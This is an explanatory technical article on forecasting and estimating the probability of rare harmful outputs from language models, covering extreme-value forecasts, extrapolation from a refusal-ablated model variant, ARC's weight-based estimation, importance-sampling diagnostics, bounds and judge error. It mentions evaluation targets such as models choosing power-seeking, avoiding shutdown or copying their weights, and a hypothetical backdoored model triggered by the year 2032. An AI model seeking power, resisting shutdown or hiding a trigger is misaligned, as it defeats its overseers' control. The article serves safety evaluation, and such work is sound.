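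A developer may test a thousand prompts before release, while users send millions afterwards. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how likely the worst of those later prompts is to produce a catastrophic output. It measures this probability for each prompt in a small evaluation set, then extrapolates from the pattern among the highest values.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, partly by analogy with the way language models improve with more training. They convert each probability p into

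ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. If S is the share of prompts with a value above ψ, a Gumbel tail implies that for large ψ

ln S = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest values in the evaluation set. Setting S to 1/n gives the value that one prompt in n exceeds, and converting it back gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, forecast = exp(−e^(−ψₙ))

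(The published formula for ψₙ has the wrong sign in front of b.) Equivalently, −ln of the forecast is proportional to n^(1/a), so each tenfold increase in n multiplies the forecast's base-10 logarithm by the same fraction.

For example, suppose a tester evaluates 1,000 wordings of the phishing request. The highest probability is 10⁻⁴, the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶, and the fitted line passes through both. The exponent therefore goes from −6 at one prompt in 100 to −4 at one in 1,000, and the line multiplies it by two thirds again for each further factor of ten. This gives an exponent of −2.67 for the worst of 10,000 wordings, a probability of 0.2%, and −1.78 for the worst of 100,000, or 1.7%. These forecasts are sensitive to small changes in the fit. If the line passed through 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴ at one prompt in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 wordings would be 0.3%, and if it passed through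 10⁻³·⁵, it would be 6%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. In most of these tests, the event was the model writing one particular sentence containing the information, or a keyword within that sentence. The probability of such an event can be calculated exactly from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. Other tests used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere, and varied the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

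The table gives average errors as factors, converted from the reported errors in powers of ten. The baseline fits a log-normal distribution to −ln p for all the evaluation prompts instead of only the highest ten.

| Quantity forecast | Behaviour | Gumbel tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | Dangerous information | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | Dangerous information | 6 | 4,500 |
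| Chance of at least one occurrence in up to 500,000 responses | Dangerous information | 19 | 330 |
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 system prompts | Misaligned choice | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of system prompts above a probability of 50% | Misaligned choice | 11 | 12,500 |

For dangerous information, forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of 47 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 100 on average. The forecasts were more accurate when Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, with 86% within a factor of ten.

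The forecasts of the highest probability for dangerous information were too low 34% of the time. The highest of n probabilities varies between sets of prompts and exceeds the one-in-n value about 63% of the time, so even forecasts from a perfectly known tail would be too low that often. This method's forecasts were too low less often, so it tends to overestimate, which is better than underestimating in a safety test.

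The small errors for misaligned choices are partly due to easy cases, in which some system prompt in the evaluation set already made the model choose the misaligned answer. Without those cases, the average absolute error rose from 0.05 to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues suggest extending the line to billions of prompts. In the phishing example, this would give a probability of about 45% for the worst of a billion wordings, but no experiment has tested an extrapolation that long. Jones and colleagues also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the evaluation prompts, an assumption that attackers who adapt to the model would violate.

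### Using simulated probabilities in the forecast

The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of harm, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword anywhere in each response. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average factor of only 1.5, but required more than a million responses.

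Importance sampling could supply these probabilities with fewer responses, as both Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues suggest. Angell and colleagues' own prediction for unseen prompts doesn't fit a tail. If F(τ) is the share of evaluated prompts with a probability of at most τ, they estimate the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ as

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If two of 2,000 evaluated prompts exceed τ, the formula gives a 99% chance that at least one of 5,000 new prompts will too. But if no evaluated prompt exceeds τ, the formula gives zero however large n is. A tail fitted to the observed values could give a nonzero estimate in that case.

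Simulated probabilities would add their own errors to that fit. Choosing the ten highest estimates favours prompts whose estimates happen to be too high. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have the same true probability, and the estimates follow a log-normal distribution with a relative error of 100%. The highest estimate will typically be about ten times the true value and the tenth highest about five times, so the fitted line will show a dangerous tail that does not exist. Estimating the ten highest again with fresh samples would remove most of this error. If the proposal never produces a prompt's harmful responses, the error is harder to correct, because the prompt's estimate will be too low to rank among the ten.

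### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri estimate a model's probability of failing on a single prompt by measuring how often altered versions of it fail. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, they mix Qwen 3 4B with a variant made by removing the internal direction associated with refusal. At each token, the mixture's logits are α times the original model's plus 1 − α times the variant's. The mixture is the original model at α = 1 and the variant, which usually complies, at α = 0.

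The program starts at α = 0.95 and lowers α in steps of 0.05, drawing ten responses at each step, until at least half of them comply. It then raises α back towards 1, drawing up to 100 responses per step, until a step produces no harmful response. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends the line to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the estimate for the original model is 10⁻⁵.

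The line should be nearly straight in the simple case where the model either complies or refuses, and a choice between two tokens at the start decides which. Mixing the logits then makes the log-odds of complying exactly linear in α, and when complying is rare, its odds and probability are almost equal. Real responses can reach the harmful content in several ways, so the line need not be straight. Pernice and Aranguri say that the relation is empirical and may break down in other settings.

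The 30-fold saving refers to ranking prompts. The test used harmful requests from HarmBench with which the original model never complied in 100 responses. It measured how well each method separated prompts that produced at least one harmful response in 100,000 from those that produced none. The new method ranked the prompts as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times as many responses. Multiplying every estimate by 100 would not change the ranking, so this result does not show how accurate the probabilities are.

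The new method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison provides little evidence about Angell and colleagues' method, because it used the variant itself as the proposal for the whole response and omitted their limits on the importance weights.

Extrapolation has an advantage for long outputs because it needs no importance weights. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to any pass-or-fail test, including attacks that take many turns of conversation. The tester needs a variant of the model that fails often in the relevant way, and the logits of both models.

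### Calculating the probability from the network

Both kinds of extrapolation start from sampled behaviour or from probabilities on particular prompts. ARC wants to calculate the probability from the network's weights, for cases where no search would find a failure. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

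The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical judge that flags an action only if 20 internal quantities are all too large. If each is too large for one input in 100 and they are independent, the probability of a flag is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This calculation doesn't require finding a flagged action. However, if all 20 quantities have the same cause and always become large together, the true probability is 1/100.

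Researchers have sketched a general procedure that treats the model and the judge as one large network. It starts with a distribution of inputs, approximates the distribution of activations after each layer, and uses the final distribution to estimate the probability that the judge flags the output. The simplest version uses a normal distribution at every layer and tracks its mean and covariances.

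Approximating one layer at a time can lose essential information. In ARC's example, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes the same function and checks that the two answers agree. They always do, so the probability that they agree is 1. An approximation that treats the answers as independent coin flips gives 0.5.

ARC acknowledges that accurate estimates are computationally infeasible for networks in general. Its researchers hope to use information about how training produced the weights to make estimates good enough to reveal that a model would sometimes cause harm deliberately.

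### Results on wide random networks

ARC later narrowed its aim to outperforming random sampling, as it explains in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Wu, Lecomte and colleagues achieve this for a simple kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Each layer of an MLP multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function to each result. Their algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over inputs made of independent standard Gaussian numbers, without running the network on any of them.

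It does this by tracking cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes the means μ to Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ to WΣWᵀ. The step through the fixed function requires an approximation, and Wu and colleagues use a series expansion.

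Higher cumulants matter a great deal in the tails. Suppose a quantity has mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant κ, and the event is a value above 3. A Gaussian approximation gives a probability of 0.00135. The next term in the series changes this to approximately

0.00135 + 0.0059κ

With κ = 0.2, the estimate nearly doubles to 0.0025. With κ = −0.3 it is negative, so the series needs further terms.

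Each sum in a wide random network is close to Gaussian because it combines many small contributions, so a few orders of cumulants are usually enough. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their faster algorithm beats plain sampling in running time by a factor proportional to the width if the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but most of the experiments use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

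One experiment used networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and defined the rare event as an internal quantity exceeding 3. The algorithm tracked cumulants up to third order and used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 plain samples. At probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶, its relative error was below 30%. Plain sampling would need about six million samples to match that precision, which is roughly 1,100 times as much arithmetic. The algorithm remained better than the alternatives down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. At sufficiently small probabilities, no method did much better than always guessing zero.

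### From random networks to language models

These results are far from an estimate for a trained language model. The theory depends on the weights being random, which they no longer are after training. ARC itself wrote earlier that treating a trained network as random would give "a terrible estimate" of the probability of catastrophe. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part that training selected and a random remainder, but leave this to future work.

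Depth is another obstacle. The mean squared error is conjectured to grow at most as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n the width and K the highest cumulant order. With eight hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm did worse than plain sampling once K reached 4.

A language model also runs once for every token it writes. A commenter on ARC's proposal argues in *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?* that there is a big gap between analysing one run of a network and analysing a chain of thought. Choosing a token is an abrupt step that smooth approximations handle badly, and a 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens would require 32,000 layer-by-layer approximations. ARC's closest experiment on language models, QLD, covers only the choice of a single token.

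### Good diagnostics, wrong estimates

A simulation that misses one kind of failure will eventually find it if the estimator is unbiased and the tester can draw enough samples. But if an extrapolation uses the wrong curve, more samples only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer.

Both errors can occur in the same test. Suppose a model can write the phishing email in two ways. It complies directly with probability 10⁻⁷, and with probability 10⁻⁵ it writes a warning about fraud that includes a complete, usable email as an illustration. The tester has a variant that complies directly 1,000 times for every time it writes such a warning.

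The tester first runs an importance sampler that uses the variant for the opening and the original model for the rest. Nearly every response is a hit with a weight of about 10⁻⁷, so a thousand samples give an estimate of 10⁻⁷. The effective sample size is close to 1,000, and the estimate barely changes between repeated runs. An email inside a warning would appear about once in 100 million samples.

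The tester then tries interpolation. The rate of direct compliance falls from 24% at α = 0.35 to 0.1% at α = 0.6, and the points lie almost exactly on a straight line. Extending the line gives an estimate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Emails inside warnings add at most 10⁻⁵ to each measured rate, too little to notice. Above α = 0.8, where the tester has no data, these emails become the main way the model fails, and the true curve levels off.

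The two estimates agree to within a factor of 1.5, but both are roughly 70 to 100 times too low. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because both depend on the same variant, which hardly ever produces the more common kind of failure.

The forecast for the worst prompt can fail in a similar way. In the earlier example, a line fitted to the ten highest of 1,000 probabilities gave 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 wordings. Suppose one user in 20,000 asks for the phishing email as dialogue in a play, and the model complies half the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing no such request, in which case the ten points would fit the line just as well. A set of 100,000 prompts would contain about five, so the highest probability would almost certainly be 50%. The model would write two or three phishing emails on average, whereas the fitted tail implies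 about 0.1.

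## Checking an estimate when the true probability is unknown

A tester can usually judge an estimate only from the samples. They can show that the estimate is noisy, but often can't show that it leaves out part of the true probability.

### Too low in 999 runs out of 1,000

Suppose a model can write the phishing email in two ways. It complies directly with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷ and puts the email into a short story about a fraudster with probability 8 × 10⁻⁷, so p is 10⁻⁶. The tester's proposal complies directly in half of its responses but writes the story only once in a million, hardly more often than the original model. If the proposal preserves the relative probabilities of responses within each group, every direct reply has an importance weight of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and every story has a weight of 0.8. The table shows what a run of 1,000 samples looks like.

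| | 999 runs in 1,000 | One run in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | about 500 direct replies | about 500 direct replies and one story |
| Estimate | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Relative error computed from the samples | 3% | 100% |
| Effective sample size of the hits | 500 | 1 |

The average over all runs is 10⁻⁶, as expected for an unbiased estimator. The true relative error of a run is about 2,500%, not much better than the 3,200% of plain sampling. But nearly every run gives an estimate that is a fifth of the true value, with an apparent error of 3%. The diagnostics look bad only in the rare run that finds a story, and a tester might well discard it as an outlier.

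If a model rarely writes a story and a run produces none, the samples look like those from a model that never writes one. Effective sample size, observed variance and any other statistic computed from those samples therefore cannot be used to distinguish the two models.

Arief and colleagues prove a version of this for a Gaussian variable, where the event is a value above γ or below −kγ and the proposal covers only the first region. The relative error computed from the samples looks small, but the estimate converges to a value that can be far too low, especially if k is less than 1, because the missed region is then the more probable one. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) presents the same result under the name "perils of under-estimation".

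Missing a region doesn't always cause a serious error. Bai and colleagues give an example in which the missed region is 0.84 times as probable as the sampled one, so estimates from runs of 1,000 samples are almost always about 46% too low. They consider this arguably acceptable because the order of magnitude is still right, but they also call for new diagnostics to detect such errors.

The usual stopping rule, which draws samples until the estimated variance falls below some tolerance, doesn't help check an estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this rule will probably stop by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, whatever the target and proposal. The number of samples needed can be exponentially larger. They argue that any check that relies on the accuracy of an importance-sampling estimate is unlikely to be a good test of that accuracy. Formulas for the required sample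 size, including those of Sanz-Alonso, are also of limited use in practice because they depend on how far the proposal is from the ideal one, which the tester doesn't know.

### What one-sided bounds prove

One guarantee holds however badly the proposal covers the event. If an estimate Z is never negative and has mean p, Markov's inequality gives

Pr(Z ≥ p/δ) ≤ δ

A nonnegative, unbiased estimate Z of the true probability p reaches p/δ in at most a fraction δ of runs, because otherwise those runs alone would push its average above p. With δ = 0.05, Z is at least 20 times too high in no more than 5% of runs, so p is greater than Z/20 with 95% confidence. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ therefore supports the claim that p is above 5 × 10⁻⁸.

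Independent repeats make this bound much tighter. Each estimate has at most a 1/2 chance of being 2p or more, so the chance that all five of a set of independent estimates are that high is at most 1/32. If the lowest of five independent estimates is 10⁻⁶, p is above 5 × 10⁻⁷ with about 97% confidence.

Wang and colleagues extend the argument to SCARCE, their version of subset simulation, in which a tester may want to stop at any level. They track the ratio of the estimated to the true probability of passing all the levels so far. If the estimated conditional probability at each level is on average no higher than the true one, given everything that came before, this ratio is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its present value. Ville's inequality states that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.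 One can prove this by stopping the process when it first reaches 1/δ and applying Markov's inequality. With δ set to 5%, the probability that the estimate reaches 20 times the true value at any level is therefore at most 5%, even if the tester decides when to stop by looking at the results.

At every level but the last, the estimated conditional probability is fixed, typically at 0.1, so the assumption requires the true one to be at least 0.1. But the algorithm sets each level from random samples, so the true probability will be slightly below 0.1 about half the time. With 1,000 independent samples per level, this would raise the limit only from 20 to about 21 after nine levels. Markov chains that mix poorly could violate the assumption by much more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may not always be in the safe direction, though they consider the condition satisfied in their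 experiments. They also describe the bound as qualitative. It allows a twentyfold overestimate, whereas their average estimates for the digit images were within 0.3% of the reference. The bound also assumes that the correction from the surrogate event to the true event is exact, so any error in that correction carries over to the bound.

Wang and colleagues call the result an upper envelope on the estimate. Like Markov's inequality, it limits how far the estimate can be above p, so it gives a lower bound on p, although the name is easy to mistake for an upper bound. A lower bound is enough to show that a model is dangerous, but showing that it is safe requires an upper bound, which neither inequality provides. For example, an estimator that returns zero in 999 runs out of 1,000 can satisfy both inequalities.

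### What an upper bound would require

The probability p is the average weight of samples from the proposal, with non-hits counted as zero. It therefore can't exceed the proposal's hit rate multiplied by the largest possible weight of a hit. In the example, half the samples are hits and the stories have a weight of 0.8, so the upper bound is 0.4. Using the largest observed weight, 4 × 10⁻⁷, would give about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which isn't a valid bound because the stories have a larger weight.

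To make this work, the tester needs a limit on the weights that also applies to failures nobody has seen. A limit on the weights of all responses isn't enough, because the weights average 1 under the proposal and their maximum is therefore at least 1. This is true even for the proposals of Angell and colleagues, which cap the weights through mixing and early switching. The limit has to be specific to the event, well below 1, and based on knowledge of how the model behaves.

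Other kinds of knowledge would also be enough, such as a complete list of the ways the event can happen, or knowing that anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure, as Arief and colleagues assume for some driving tests. Without any such knowledge, the tester has only the upper bound from plain sampling, which is roughly 3/n after n runs without the event. Drawing half of the 1,000 responses from the unmodified model would give a bound of 0.6%, which is valid without assumptions but about 6,000 times larger than p.

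### Where reference probabilities come from

Researchers test their estimators on events whose probabilities they can find in another way. The simplest way is to draw a very large plain sample. By Parulekar and Liu's calculation, the 2³² runs used for Wu and Hilton's benchmark give a relative error of 4.8% for an event of probability 10⁻⁷ and 15% at 10⁻⁸, compared with 48% for the rarest targets. Such a large sample is practical because the benchmark's models are tiny and produce only one token per run. For their profanity events, Yang and colleagues sampled 512,000 texts of up to 50 tokens, which gave a relative error of 15% at a probability of 8.6 × 10⁻⁵.

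They obtained far more precise references for the event that a particular token v appears anywhere in a text. If v appears at all, it appears for the first time at exactly one position. The indicator h, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, is therefore a sum over positions:

h(x) = Σ 1[xᵢ = v] × 1[v is not among x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Given the text before position i, the second factor is already settled, and the first has the average value P(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), which the model computes anyway. Replacing the first factor with this probability leaves the expected value unchanged:

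p = E[Σ P(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) × 1[v is not among x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁]]

For example, if the model assigns token v probabilities of 1, 3 and 2 in a billion at the three positions of an ordinary text that doesn't contain v, the text contributes 6 × 10⁻⁹, whereas plain sampling would record zero.

The rarest event on GPT-2 Small with 50 tokens has a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Estimating it with 1,024,000 texts gave a relative error of 0.74%. Plain sampling would need about 4.6 trillion texts to reach the same error.

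The identity also holds when several tokens must appear, but then a text contributes only at positions where exactly one required token is missing. For one sequence of three tokens with a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, the estimate from 512,000 texts had a relative error of 7.2%, compared with 125% for plain sampling.

Even these reference values could be too low if the sample misses rare texts that make v likely. Suppose one text in ten million contains an unusual phrase after which v is almost certain. Such texts would add about 10⁻⁷ to the probability of v, but a sample of 1,024,000 texts would have a 90% chance of containing none. The reported error of 0.74% is calculated from the sampled texts, so it would not reflect the omission. This seems unlikely to matter for most tokens, because they can follow many ordinary beginnings.

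The identity doesn't apply to a phishing email, which has no decisive last token whose probability the tester could read off.

### How to score an error

When a reference is available, the ranking of the estimators depends on the error measure. Let r be the estimate divided by p. Relative squared error is (r − 1)², and for an unbiased estimator its average over many runs is the square of the relative error. The Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used, is 1/r + ln r − 1. Log error is |log₁₀ r|, the number of orders of magnitude between the estimate and p.

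Parulekar and Liu's Shifted-Power Bregman loss is a family of measures. For an estimate x, it is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

where the integral runs from p to x. The number α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. At 1.5, being too low by some factor costs the same as being too high by that factor, apart from a tiny effect of ε. A larger α makes underestimates more expensive, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The small shift ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The table shows the scores for p = 10⁻⁶, with the values of ε from their main comparisons.

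| Measure | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative squared error | 81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 1.40 | 6.70 | infinite |
| Log error | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1,065 |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 | 3.0 million |

Relative squared error is a poor choice for safety work, because an estimator that always returns zero scores far better than one that is always ten times too high. Yang and colleagues saw this in their own tests, where the estimates were worst for a token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, and most of them were far too low. Yet that token had the largest improvement over plain sampling when measured by relative squared error.

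The average squared error is also hard to measure. In the stories example, it is about 640, nearly all of it from the one run in 1,000 that is 800 times too high. A researcher who made 100 runs would have a 90% chance of missing such a run, and would then report 0.64.

Yang and colleagues therefore use the 95th percentile of the log error over repeated estimates. In the same example it is 0.7, which correctly indicates that a typical run's estimate is five times too low. But the worst 5% of runs don't affect this measure, so an estimator that returned zero in 4% of runs could still score well. An estimator that returns zero in more than 5% of runs has an infinite score, however good its other estimates are.

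Under the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, the penalty for an estimate of zero depends on ε and on the true probability p. At α = 1.5, the penalty is 1,065 when p = 10⁻⁶ but only about 30 when p = 10⁻⁹. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks.

The measures also favour different estimates when a tester is unsure of p. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸. The expected number of harmful responses depends on the mean, 5 × 10⁻⁵, and reporting the mean minimises the expected Itakura–Saito loss. The expected squared log error is instead smallest at 10⁻⁶, which is 50 times lower. Parulekar and Liu designed their loss so that the mean would be the best estimate, and it is if the factor p^(α−2) is left out. With that factor, which puts events of different rarity on the same scale, the best estimate at α = 1.5 is again 10⁻⁶.

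### When the judge is wrong

All these measures take the judge's decisions as the definition of the event. For most purposes, though, the tester cares about responses that really are harmful. Suppose such responses have a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the judge catches all of them but also flags one safe response in 10,000. The measured rate is then

10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

which is about a hundred times too high, and 99% of the flagged responses are harmless. A better sampler wouldn't help. The ideal proposal for this judge would spend 99% of its samples on false alarms and return 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ every time.

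Harmful responses that the judge misses usually distort the estimate less than harmless ones it flags. If the judge misses a fifth of the harmful responses, their measured rate falls by only a fifth. The error can be much larger if the judge misses the most common kind of failure altogether.

Subtracting the false alarms is rarely practical. Even if the tester knew the false-alarm rate to within 1% of its value, the uncertainty would be 10⁻⁶, as large as the probability being estimated. It is better to check flagged responses to see what fraction are harmful, then apply Wang and colleagues' correction for the judge's precision and recall. But precision here is about 1%, so the tester would need to check around 10,000 flagged responses to find 100 harmful ones. Recall is even harder to measure, because it depends on harmful responses that the judge didn't flag.

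Judge error also affects how to read the plain-sampling results of Angell and colleagues, who counted the queries for which at least one of 10,000 responses was flagged. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would have a flagged response for 63% of the queries. The rate must have been lower for Olmo-3-7B, where the share was only 17.9%, but two false alarms per 100,000 responses would be enough to produce that figure. The same rate would explain only a small part of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. These calculations don't show that the judge made such errors, but a count of rare flagged responses means little until someone has read them.

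### Checks a tester can make

Independent repeats are the easiest check, but they mainly measure random error. In the example with the stories, 20 repeats have a 98% chance of all agreeing on an estimate that is five times too low. Parulekar and Liu's repeated splitting runs also agreed closely even when the estimates were far off. Repeats are more informative if the tester also trains a new proposal each time, since a new training run may find a different kind of failure. If one estimate is far above the others, the tester should look at the responses behind it before dismissing it.

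Comparing several proposals can reveal what one of them misses. Suppose a second proposal writes the story in 1% of its responses. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten stories, and the tester can compute the weight each would have had under the first proposal. That weight is 0.8, two million times the weight of a direct reply, so the first proposal almost never writes the story. If the tester draws each response from one of the two proposals at random and computes its weight using the average of their probabilities, the relative error is about 36% for 1,000 samples, even if the second proposal never complies directly.

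The same calculation works for any harmful response that the original model could have written to the prompt, whether it comes from a user report, a red-teaming exercise (a deliberate search for failures) or an old log. It takes one pass through each model and no new sampling. A very large weight shows that the proposal gives that response too little probability, but not how many similar responses exist. If the weight is normal, the proposal covers this failure but may still miss others.

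A tester can also plant events of known probability. For instance, a colleague could alter the program that runs the model so that it inserts a marked passage after certain ordinary openings, at a rate that only the colleague knows. The person who builds the proposal distribution would know what counts as the event but not which openings lead to it. Even if the method finds all of ten independently chosen routes, the 95% upper bound on its chance of missing a route of that kind is 26%. The planted routes may also be easier to find than the model's own, especially if the colleague and the tester imagine similar failures. Token events with first-hit references take less work, but they resemble a phishing email even less than the planted passages do.

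Finally, someone should read the responses with the largest weights. When a few responses account for most of the estimate, one false alarm among them can make it much too high. Removing false alarms can only lower the estimate, so the tester should also read the highest-weight responses that the judge passed as safe. To correct for false alarms without bias, the tester can sample flagged responses at random in proportion to their weights. If a careful reader confirms 60 out of 100, the tester should multiply the estimate by 0.6, which has a standard error of about 0.05.
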